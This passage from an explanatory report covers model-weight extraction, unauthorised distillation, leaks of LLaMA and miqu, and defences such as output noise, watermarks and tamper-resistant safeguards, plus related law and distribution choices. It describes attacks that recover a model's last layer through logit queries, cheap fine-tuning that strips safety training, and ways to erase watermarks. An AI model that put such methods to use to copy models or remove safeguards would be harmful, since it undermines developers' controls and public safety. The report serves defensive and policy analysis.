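Hosted services didn't publish all the scores. OpenAI's service reported the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined the two features to work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

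The last layer is a small part of the model. In the Llama example it has

32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 131 million weights

or about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers, and no immediate practical use for this one.

The attack takes far fewer queries on the customer's own machine. An engine calculates a score for every possible token before it chooses one, so if that choice happens outside protected hardware, the customer can read all the scores. Slightly more than 4,096 short prompts would then be enough to recover the last layer, and would take a few minutes at 20 tokens per second. Recovering ada's last layer through OpenAI's service took up to 20 million queries.

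### Training an imitation

Distillation works on models of any size, because the copier doesn't have to solve for anything. The copier collects questions and answers, then trains a new model, called the student, until its answers resemble the original's. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A copier who has only the text sets pᵢ to 1 for the token that appeared and to 0 for all the others. Each answer then teaches the student less, since the text doesn't reveal which other tokens the original nearly chose.

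AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 several American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their hosted models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026). The table shows figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figures, from a letter to two senators, come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

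| Announced | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
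| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Some of the exchanges weren't written for training. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds that SenseTime allegedly bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which suggests there is already a market for models' answers.

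None of the three companies named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian disputed the motive for the accusations more than the numbers in them. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as common practice.

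Outsiders can't check the numbers, which come from Anthropic's records. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it used the February announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six named Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

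### Collecting answers without a server

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. It also looked for thousands of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts. It could close those accounts, but the resellers behind them opened new ones, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. A developer whose model runs on the customer's machine sees none of this unless the app keeps a record and sends it back. The customer can prevent that by disconnecting the machine or altering the app, and the developer has no account to close.

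A rough estimate shows how long the collection would take. Suppose a copier wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens, and a consumer device produces 20 tokens per second. One device needs

1,000,000,000 / 20 = 50,000,000 seconds ≈ 579 days

and a hundred devices need about 5.8 days. At the same rate, a hundred devices would take three months to produce 16 million answers, roughly the total that Anthropic reported in February, and 2.4 years to produce the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba. The speed and the length of the answers are assumptions. A PC with a good graphics card could be many times faster if the app let it work on several prompts together, because the engine could then read the weights once for all of them.

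The computation costs the copier little. If a device draws 50 watts, producing a billion tokens takes about 700 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $100 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Exame, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic's Fable model costs $50 per million output tokens, or $50,000 per billion. Fable is far stronger than any model that fits on a phone, so its answers are also worth more to a copier.

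A developer can limit how many answers the app gives, but if the limit is in ordinary software, the device's owner can change it, as they can a licence check. Protected hardware or an activation server could enforce the limit. Even then, with a limit of 200 answers a day per device, someone with a hundred devices could collect a million answers in 50 days.

### What an imitation keeps and loses

An imitation is best at the kind of question the copier asked, so copiers can choose which abilities to copy. Anthropic reports that the February campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade other answers so that it could train its own model on the grades. In areas the questions didn't cover, an imitation's abilities depend on what it learned elsewhere.

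Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who could get the model's answers for only a small number of images made a poor copy. An attacker with unlimited access to a local model could collect far more answers, so their result probably understates how well distillation can work in that case.

There is much less evidence for large language models. Anthropic says that its competitors' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its February announcement gives the number of exchanges and no measure of how closely any resulting model resembles Claude. The accused companies also train on a lot of other data, so Claude's contribution is hard to separate.

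Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It offers no measurements here either, but the reasoning is sound. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and the copier can leave them out. If the original relies on a separate filter to block answers, distillation doesn't copy that filter into the student.

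### Defences at the output

A developer can withhold the probabilities and return only text. This made the attack on the last layer harder but did not stop it. Carlini and colleagues needed about 0.25 queries per score when they could see the five highest probabilities, and about 3.7 when they could see none but could still adjust the scores. Withholding probabilities also slows distillation, although the copier can still train on the text. When the model runs on the owner's machine, the probabilities are in memory, so this defence works only if protected hardware chooses each token.

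Another defence is to add noise to the scores. If the noise is different each time, an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and average it away. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, therefore calculate the noise from a secret key and the model's internal numbers, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise. Their best version first reshapes the scores:

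new score = log(1 + e^(α × score)) + noise

where α is a number chosen for each prompt. The formula barely changes the order of the highest scores but squeezes the low ones together, so the noise does less damage to the answers. In tests on Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, attackers could no longer find the model's width. Its result on a general knowledge test fell from 57.78% to 56.55%, while simpler kinds of noise that also stopped the attack lowered it to between 44.75% and 55.28%.

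Boyle and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence. Their method protects only the width and the last layer. It does little against distillation, because it is designed to leave the model's most likely answers almost unchanged. An owner who can read memory can also take the scores before the app adds the noise. The method should work as well inside a TEE as on a server, and it has the advantage of not needing a limit on the number of queries.

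Watermarking the answers is meant to expose an imitation after someone has trained it. In one common method, a secret rule marks half the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the software slightly favours green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

so 140 green tokens would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A student trained on such text may pick up the same preference, which the developer can then look for in its answers. But Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *δ-Steal*, report that an imitator can prevent the watermark from showing up in the student, with a success rate of up to 96.95%.

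The software that favours green tokens is as exposed on the customer's machine as the noise is. A customer who can read the original scores can choose tokens without it. The developer could instead train the preference into the weights, so that the model produces watermarked text without extra software. Anthropic says it is working on changes to its models that would make their answers less useful for distillation. Those changes could also be built into the weights, but Anthropic has not published a description or a test of them.

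## Redistribution, tracing and legal remedies after a break

Someone who has extracted a model can give it to people who could not have extracted it themselves. The developer can then ask websites to take the copy down, look for a mark that shows which customer it came from, or go to court.

### Why one success can be enough

Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that a work has to leak only once to spread widely. Their argument assumes that a few customers will always manage to get a widely sold work into a form they can copy, that people copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files without permission, from lending discs to friends to using file-sharing networks.

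The argument also depends on people owning hardware that can use the copy. Any PC can play a film, and most can run a 4 GB model. Few people own the hardware to run a model of several hundred gigabytes, so it would probably spread less widely. A company or a government could still use it.

A large number of attackers can make success likely even when each has a tiny chance. If n attackers work independently and each succeeds with probability p, then

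P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 attackers with a 0.1% chance each, this gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and for 10,000 attackers it gives more than 99.99%.

Real attackers aren't independent, since they face the same protection and often use the same tools. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the protection has a flaw, and that each attacker then has a 1% chance of finding it. If there is no flaw, nobody succeeds. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.1%, but for 1,000 attackers the chance of at least one success is now

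10% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

When attackers share knowledge, each discovery improves everyone's chances, as it did for the hobbyists who broke the copy protection on HD DVDs. The number of serious attackers can be very small. For several years, apparently only two people were cracking Denuvo, and a thousand beginners following the same instructions would have added little.

### Two models that leaked

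LLaMA and "miqu", the two best-known leaked language models, got out when someone who already had usable weights passed them on. Nobody extracted either model from an application, so the leaks are not evidence of how well copy protection works, but they do show what happens once a copy is circulating.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a full copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloaded it through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send each other pieces of the file, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

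Meta asked Hugging Face, a website where people share models, to remove copies of the leaked LLaMA weights. It also sent GitHub, which hosts software, a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Both companies complied, but the BitTorrent copies stayed available. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. The takedowns made the weights a little harder to find and showed that Meta still stood by its licence, but they couldn't delete copies people already had.

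In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The uploaded weights were rounded, but other users converted them back into a standard format and built new models from them. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but didn't demand that they take the files down.

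### What people can do with the weights

Someone who has the weights can discard the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that this retraining cost less than $200 and left the model's general abilities largely intact.

The new owner can also compress the model, which makes it easier to store and pass on. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model can be compressed if the owner is willing to retrain it afterwards. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

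A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The researchers were mainly concerned with theft from data centres, where models are large and attackers want to move less data. A phone model that the developer has already rounded to 4 bits per weight cannot be shrunk as much.

### Weights that resist modification

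Some researchers have tried to make weights that stop working properly when someone changes them. *MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) describes a way to convert a trained network into one that gives the same answers but is extremely sensitive to changes. The general idea is to use large numbers that cancel out. In a simplified example, the developer replaces a weight w with two much larger ones:

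wx = (w + N)x − Nx

If w is 2 and N is a million, the result is still 2x. But if an attacker changes the first large weight by 0.1%, the result becomes about 1,002x.

An attacker who recognises this construction can subtract N and recover w. The developer also can no longer round the weights to fit the model on a phone, because rounding changes them too. The method does not stop anyone from using the model as it is.

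More recent work tries to protect only a language model's safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues train a model against simulated attackers. The training program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability the attack restores, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack restores less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the program tries to reduce

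loss = ordinary errors(θ) + λ × harmful ability(A(θ))

where λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. The researchers reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Later tests were less encouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning setup could make the protection fail. An attacker can keep trying methods that the designers didn't think of and so didn't train against.

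Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained this way withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added afterwards, although the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. This is probably the most durable approach so far, but it works only for knowledge the developer is willing to leave out, and a copied model keeps all its other abilities.

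### A different mark for each customer

A developer who can't prevent leaks may still be able to trace them by putting a different watermark in each customer's copy. The developer can hide one bit of information, b, by making tiny changes to many weights. Let b be +1 or −1, and give each of R chosen weights a secret sign sᵢ, also +1 or −1. The developer then changes each weight by a small amount γ:

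w′ᵢ = wᵢ + γ b sᵢ

To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds up the results:

Σ sᵢw′ᵢ = Σ sᵢwᵢ + γ b R

The original weights are unrelated to the secret signs, so the first sum on the right mostly cancels out. Its size is typically about σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, which in this simple version makes the watermark six times as large as that noise. With 10,000 weights, each changes by only 6% of σ.

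The researchers' watermark stored 128 bits in one layer, plus error-correcting bits. They calculated which way further training would push the weights and designed the watermark to avoid that direction. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and they could recover the whole message. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU.

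The watermark wasn't tested against deliberate attempts to remove it. The fine-tuning was also light, using about 1/800 as many tokens as it took to restore the compressed model. The watermark's message was intended to record when and where a stolen copy left a data centre, but it could just as well hold a customer number, and twenty bits would be enough for a million customers.

Delivering the watermarked copies is harder, because developers normally send everyone the same file. Sending each customer a separate 4 GB file would be more expensive, since download services save money by storing one copy near many users. If the app added the watermark on the customer's device, the customer would have a chance to copy the unmarked model first.

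The designers of AACS faced the same difficulty, because factories press identical discs by the million. Their solution was to let a studio include several slightly different versions of certain scenes, each encrypted with its own key. A player had the key to only one version of each scene, so a pirated film contained a pattern of versions that pointed to the player it came from. With two versions of each of 20 scenes, there are

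2²⁰ ≈ 1 million patterns

A model developer could trace leaked copies the way AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, traces leaked films, but with different versions of 20 layers instead of 20 scenes. Everyone would download the same file, which would be larger because it held two versions of those layers, and each customer's keys would decrypt only one version of each. After a successful trace, AACS can shut the player out of future discs. A developer can refuse to give the customer the next model, but that may not matter to someone who already has the one they wanted.

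### Customers who compare copies

Two customers, or one person who buys two copies under different names, can find the watermarks by comparing their copies, since the copies differ only in their watermarks. They can then weaken the watermarks by averaging the weights. In the simple scheme above, averaging c copies reduces each customer's watermark to 1/c of its strength, so averaging six copies would bring it down to the level of the noise. But the developer can subtract the original weights before reading the watermark, which removes most of the noise unless the customers have also retrained the model.

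Mathematicians have designed codes that identify at least one of the customers even after they combine their copies. A code that Gábor Tardos published in 2003 needs about 100 c² ln(1/ε) bits to resist c customers, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent one. For ten customers working together and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false accusation, that is

100 × 10² × 21 = 210,000 bits

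Later codes are several times shorter than Tardos's, but still much longer than the 128 bits in the compression paper. If each bit needed its own 10,000 weights, Tardos's code would take up 2.1 billion weights, about half of a large phone model. The bits could share weights, but nobody seems to have shown that a watermark of this size works in a language model after fine-tuning.

### Watermarks that show ownership

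A simpler kind of watermark identifies a model's owner but not the customer. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues propose that app stores add it, since many app developers don't know how to. The store trains the model to give a secret response to a special input, such as a photograph with a small square in one corner. The store can later send that input to a suspicious app and check for the secret response, even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model.

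The researchers succeeded in adding such a watermark to 327 of 403 apps (81%). They argue that a thief who doesn't know the secret can only add another watermark, which leaves the first one readable. The thief could then claim to own the model too, but a dated record at the app store would help settle the dispute.

Owners of language models need a watermark that survives fine-tuning, because people who copy these models often retrain them. In *KINGUARD*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 300 invented stories about two families. They then gave it the first half of each story and compared its continuation with the real second half. A model that had learned the stories should do better on them than on other texts. The score for this difference runs from 50% (no difference) to 100%.

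KinGuard scored between 62% and 100% on three models after they were fine-tuned on three datasets. Two older methods, which train the model to give a fixed, secret reply to a strange prompt, mostly dropped to zero. The lower KinGuard scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model never trained on KinGuard's stories scored 55%. The older methods' percentages measure how often the model gave the secret reply, so zero for them corresponds to about 50% for KinGuard.

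Tracing a leaked model to its source, however accurately, doesn't recover the copies. The developer can close the customer's account or sue, but the customer may be innocent if someone else took the model from their machine. Mensch described the leaked miqu files as watermarked, and Mistral knew that a customer's employee had leaked them, but people had already downloaded the model.

### The US law on breaking copy protection

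In the United States, breaking copy protection can be illegal even if someone never shares a copy. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work and bypassing or disabling the protection. The law also bans supplying tools whose main purpose is circumvention. One exception allows a program's lawful user to circumvent protection to make other software work with it, but this wouldn't cover someone who just wants a copy of the model.

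Section 1201 prohibits bypassing access controls, so it gives little help to a developer whose model has no encryption or other protection. Developers who encrypt their models have a stronger claim, although *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, may give defendants an argument. The appeals court decided that a cartridge check didn't control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory. Someone who copied decrypted weights from a phone's memory could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker because Lexmark hadn't encrypted the printer's software.

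Courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. The court in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, required a connection. The appeals court for California and neighbouring states rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which makes California an attractive place for rights holders to sue.

### Do weights have copyright?

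It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. US copyright requires human creativity, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work or expense is no substitute. A developer chooses the architecture and training data, but an automatic process then calculates billions of numbers that no person chose. Developers can reply that their choices shape the result, and that weights resemble a computer program because they make a computer produce particular outputs. No US court seems to have settled the question.

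In its copyright notice to GitHub, Meta assumed that copyright protects LLaMA's weights. GitHub's compliance doesn't confirm that it does, because hosting companies usually remove material when they receive a valid notice, to avoid liability.

Two European rulings from November 2025 concern whether model weights contain copies of other people's works. A court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

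A developer whose copyright in the weights is doubtful can rely on copyright in the rest of the app, which is ordinary software that people wrote. If the same protection covers both, breaking it may violate section 1201 even if the weights aren't copyrightable. This argument is weaker if the developer encrypts the model file separately, as many do.

### Trade secrets and European law

Trade-secret law fits weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require creativity. The owner has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and encrypting the model would help to show that they did. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 says that reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a secret, so a customer who bought the app honestly and took it apart may have a defence. Most developers try to remove that defence by forbidding reverse engineering in the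 licence, but it isn't certain how far such a clause affects a trade-secret claim. Someone who later downloads the weights from a stranger has never agreed to the licence.

The law works best against someone like the employee who leaked miqu, if that person had promised confidentiality. It helps much less once the weights are on public websites, because information that everyone can get is no longer secret.

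The European Union's rules are similar. Its 2016 trade secrets directive lets people study and take apart a product they lawfully have, unless they are under a valid duty not to. Its 2001 copyright directive requires member states to ban circumventing effective protection and selling tools for doing so. The ban covers both copy and access controls, but again only for material that copyright or a related right protects.

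Ordinary computer programs come under a separate directive, which mainly targets people who distribute circumvention tools or keep them for commercial purposes. A European court would therefore have to decide whether a model is a program, some other kind of protected work, or neither. The EU's special right for databases, which some lawyers suggest applying to models, covers collections of items that people can look up individually, whereas a single weight means nothing on its own.

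### The 2024 decision on AI research

Section 1201 can also affect researchers who break a model's protection to study how it behaves. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on temporary exemptions, with advice from the US Copyright Office. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour.

The Copyright Office recognised that the research mattered but found that section 1201 wasn't the main obstacle to it. The evidence was largely about hosted services, whose owners can close a researcher's account or prohibit tests in their terms of use, and an exemption wouldn't have stopped them from doing either.

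That reasoning doesn't fit encrypted models on people's own devices, where a researcher may have to break the encryption to examine the weights. An existing exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but it is less clear that it covers research into bias. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. These exemptions permit only the act of circumvention, so a researcher who published a tool for it could still break the law.

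### Denuvo's case against voices38

In September 2026 Denuvo GmbH, Irdeto's Austrian subsidiary, used section 1201 to sue the game cracker voices38. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the 26 games in its complaint, and none of the publishers joined the suit (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue, and Denuvo argues that the cracks hurt its business. This is apparently the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in a US court.

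A company that sells protection for AI models could try the same thing, but it would first have to show that its product protected a copyrighted work. This is easy to show for a game but uncertain for a model's weights.

Denuvo wants damages and a court order that would stop voices38 from circumventing its protection in "any past, present, or future video game", as VGC quotes the complaint. Under the DMCA, a plaintiff can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention instead of proving its actual losses. If the court counted one act per game, the total would be $5,200 to $65,000, which is very little compared with the sales of a successful game. The order could be more useful, since Van der Sar expects it would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed.

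The case can't go much further until Denuvo finds out who voices38 is. In October it asked the court for permission to demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that Valve and Reddit had already refused to share user data without a legal order, and that Discord hadn't replied. The court approved the request on 16 October, according to the Chinese news report *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (IT之家, 2026).

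Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the records didn't identify anyone. Discord had only a deleted account with no email or internet address. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records for seven Steam accounts, which had seven different email addresses and billing or login data from countries including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. One of the accounts was marked as deleted on the day the court approved the request. Denuvo takes this as a sign that voices38 knows about the case, but IT之家 reports that voices38 denies owning any of the seven accounts.

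In late November Denuvo asked for another 90 days, until 15 March 2027. It wants to approach email and internet providers next, and to investigate a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each crack. Each step would need further court permission or legal action abroad.

The lawsuit may have affected others more than it affected Voices38. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* says the bypass group DenuvOwO reportedly cited the case as a concern when it disbanded, though it wasn't a defendant. Voices38 has kept releasing cracks, and announced the one for Phantom Blade Zero from a new Reddit account with a zero in place of the "o".

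## Choosing how to distribute a powerful model

A developer can avoid most of these attacks by not giving customers the model. In 2022 Shevlane argued for this approach, called structured access, which lets people use an AI system without giving them what they need to alter or rebuild it.

His argument depends on how two kinds of control interact. Use controls determine who can use a system and for what. They include refusals trained into the model, filters on its output and rules about which customers to accept. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from changing the system or making their own version. A developer who has only use controls loses them as soon as someone retrains the model, deletes the filter or passes a copy to a person the developer would have turned away.

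Shevlane gives DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of a half-measure. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model wasn't useful without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that a developer can't separate good uses from bad ones by withholding part of the package.

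He compares AI developers to laboratories that print DNA to order and can screen each order for dangerous sequences. Once customers own the printing machines, the only remaining safeguard is a lock inside the machine, which some researchers have proposed. Copy protection is a similar lock for a downloadable model.

Shevlane thought such locks were worth developing but called local deployment "an uphill struggle". Two of the methods he listed, MimosaNet and Deep-Lock, are indeed weak against an owner who can watch the model run. He accepted that some systems have to run locally. A self-driving car, for example, can't rely on a constant connection, though its maker can put the software in hardware that is hard for the owner to reach.

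### Five forms of distribution

The table shows who can do what under each form.

| Form | Copy the weights | Alter the model | Monitor its use | Update it | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone | Only the person running it | Users, if they want the new version | Nobody |
| Protected consumer app | Developer, and customers who defeat the protection | The same people | Developer, if the app reports back | Developer, on connected devices | Developer, except for extracted copies |
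| Sealed appliance at a customer's site | Developer, and customers who defeat the hardware | The same people | Depends on the design and contract | Operator | Operator, except for extracted copies |
| Inference shared with a server | Customers, for the part on their device | Customers, for that part | Developer, for requests that reach the server | Developer | Developer, for the server's part |
| Hosted access | Developer and its cloud company | Developer, and customers within set limits | Developer | Developer | Developer |

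A developer who distributes a model in a protected consumer app has many of the powers over honest customers that it would have with a hosted service, but almost none over someone who has extracted the model. The other ways of distributing a model to run locally differ mainly in how hard the model is to extract and how much of it the customer has.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes an appliance that has let customers run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres since December 2026. The customer supplies the space and electricity. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, installs the chips, network and software, and runs them to the same standards as its own sites. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the available models, with Fable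 in some regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

The hardware includes an isolation system called Nitro v7. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives this system as one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. Amazon presents it mainly as a way to protect customers by stopping AWS staff from reaching data on the chips. Protecting the weights from the customer is a different task, and physical attacks on TEEs suggest it is hard when the machine is in the customer's building. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but this is the vendor's own claim.

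An appliance still has advantages over a consumer app. AWS knows who each customer is, and its staff look after the machine. A bank that opened the case would risk its contract and its reputation, whereas someone experimenting with a phone app risks very little. There are also far fewer appliances than phones, so fewer people could try to extract the model.

Google has sold something similar for longer. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers readers to training on how to protect weights in use with confidential virtual machines and remote attestation. The system ranges from one server to hundreds of racks and is also available "air-gapped", with no connection to the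 outside. A developer can't monitor or switch off an air-gapped model remotely, so to withdraw it, the developer has to send someone to the site or rely on a licence that expires.

Privacy also limits monitoring. Amazon promises that model providers have no access to customers' content. A bank wants that privacy, but it also prevents Anthropic from reading suspicious prompts. Automatic filters can run inside the appliance, but beyond that, the developer depends on choosing customers carefully.

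Developers can split inference between a device and a server in two ways. In the simpler design, a small model on the device handles easy or private requests, and the app sends hard ones to a large model on the server. According to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, PrismML, which compresses models to fit on phones, has this use in mind. Customers can copy only the small model, because they never receive the large one.

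The alternative is to keep some layers of a single model on the server. The device can't produce an answer alone, but the design may have the same weakness as those that hide a few layers in a TEE, because an attacker can try to train replacements for the missing layers. It also needs a fast connection. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server and come back, and the app has to exchange one for every token, it can produce at most

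1 / 0.05 = 20 tokens per second

A design that went back to the server for each of 32 layers would take 1.6 seconds per token.

With hosted access, the developer can also vary how much access each customer gets. Shevlane suggests checking proposed changes before fine-tuning the model for a customer, and letting approved researchers examine its internals more closely. A researcher could submit a program that analyses the weights and receive only the results. Hosting doesn't prevent distillation, but the developer can at least count the questions sent to the model.

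### Why a month is enough for a game

The study of Denuvo-protected games found that sales fall quickly after release. A game publisher can therefore be satisfied with temporary protection, because control of the game isn't worth much by the time the publisher loses it.

A dangerous capability doesn't lose its value on the same schedule. Suppose that a game earns 60% of its revenue in the first month, and that a model could help people cause harm at a steady rate for five years. These are invented numbers, but they show the difference. A month without a crack protects 60% of the game's revenue. A month without an extraction removes only

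1 month / 60 months ≈ 1.7%

of the time in which the model could do harm. The publisher and the AI developer could buy the same protection, see it fail on the same day, and have good reason to judge it differently.

A developer may also need longer than a month to discover that a model is dangerous. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. A developer who hosts a model can withdraw it or limit what it does after discovering serious harm. If someone has already extracted the model from an app, the developer can only fix the next version.

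### When delay helps

Delay is useful when somebody can use the time to remove the danger. If defenders need D months to prepare and the protection lasts t months, the dangerous period lasts

max(0, D − t) months

If defenders need six months to prepare and copy protection lasts only one, five dangerous months remain. Protection that lasts all six months would leave none. In the five-year example above, six months of protection would remove only a tenth of the harm if nobody prepared, but all of it if defenders could finish preparing in time.

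Computer security comes closest to meeting these conditions, because software makers can repair the flaws that a model finds. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards, but only if they have access to those closed models and know how long they have. Delay helps much less where there is nothing to repair, as with advice on making a weapon.

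A delay also has to last until people have installed a fix, not just until someone has written it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

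Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, believed no Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The safeguards included software to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave that software out.

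Two weeks gives people outside the company very little time to prepare, but Z.ai chose the delay and could have extended it. A developer who relies on copy protection doesn't know when it will fail, and may not find out when it does, because an attacker who extracts the model has no reason to announce it.

### If an equally good model is already free

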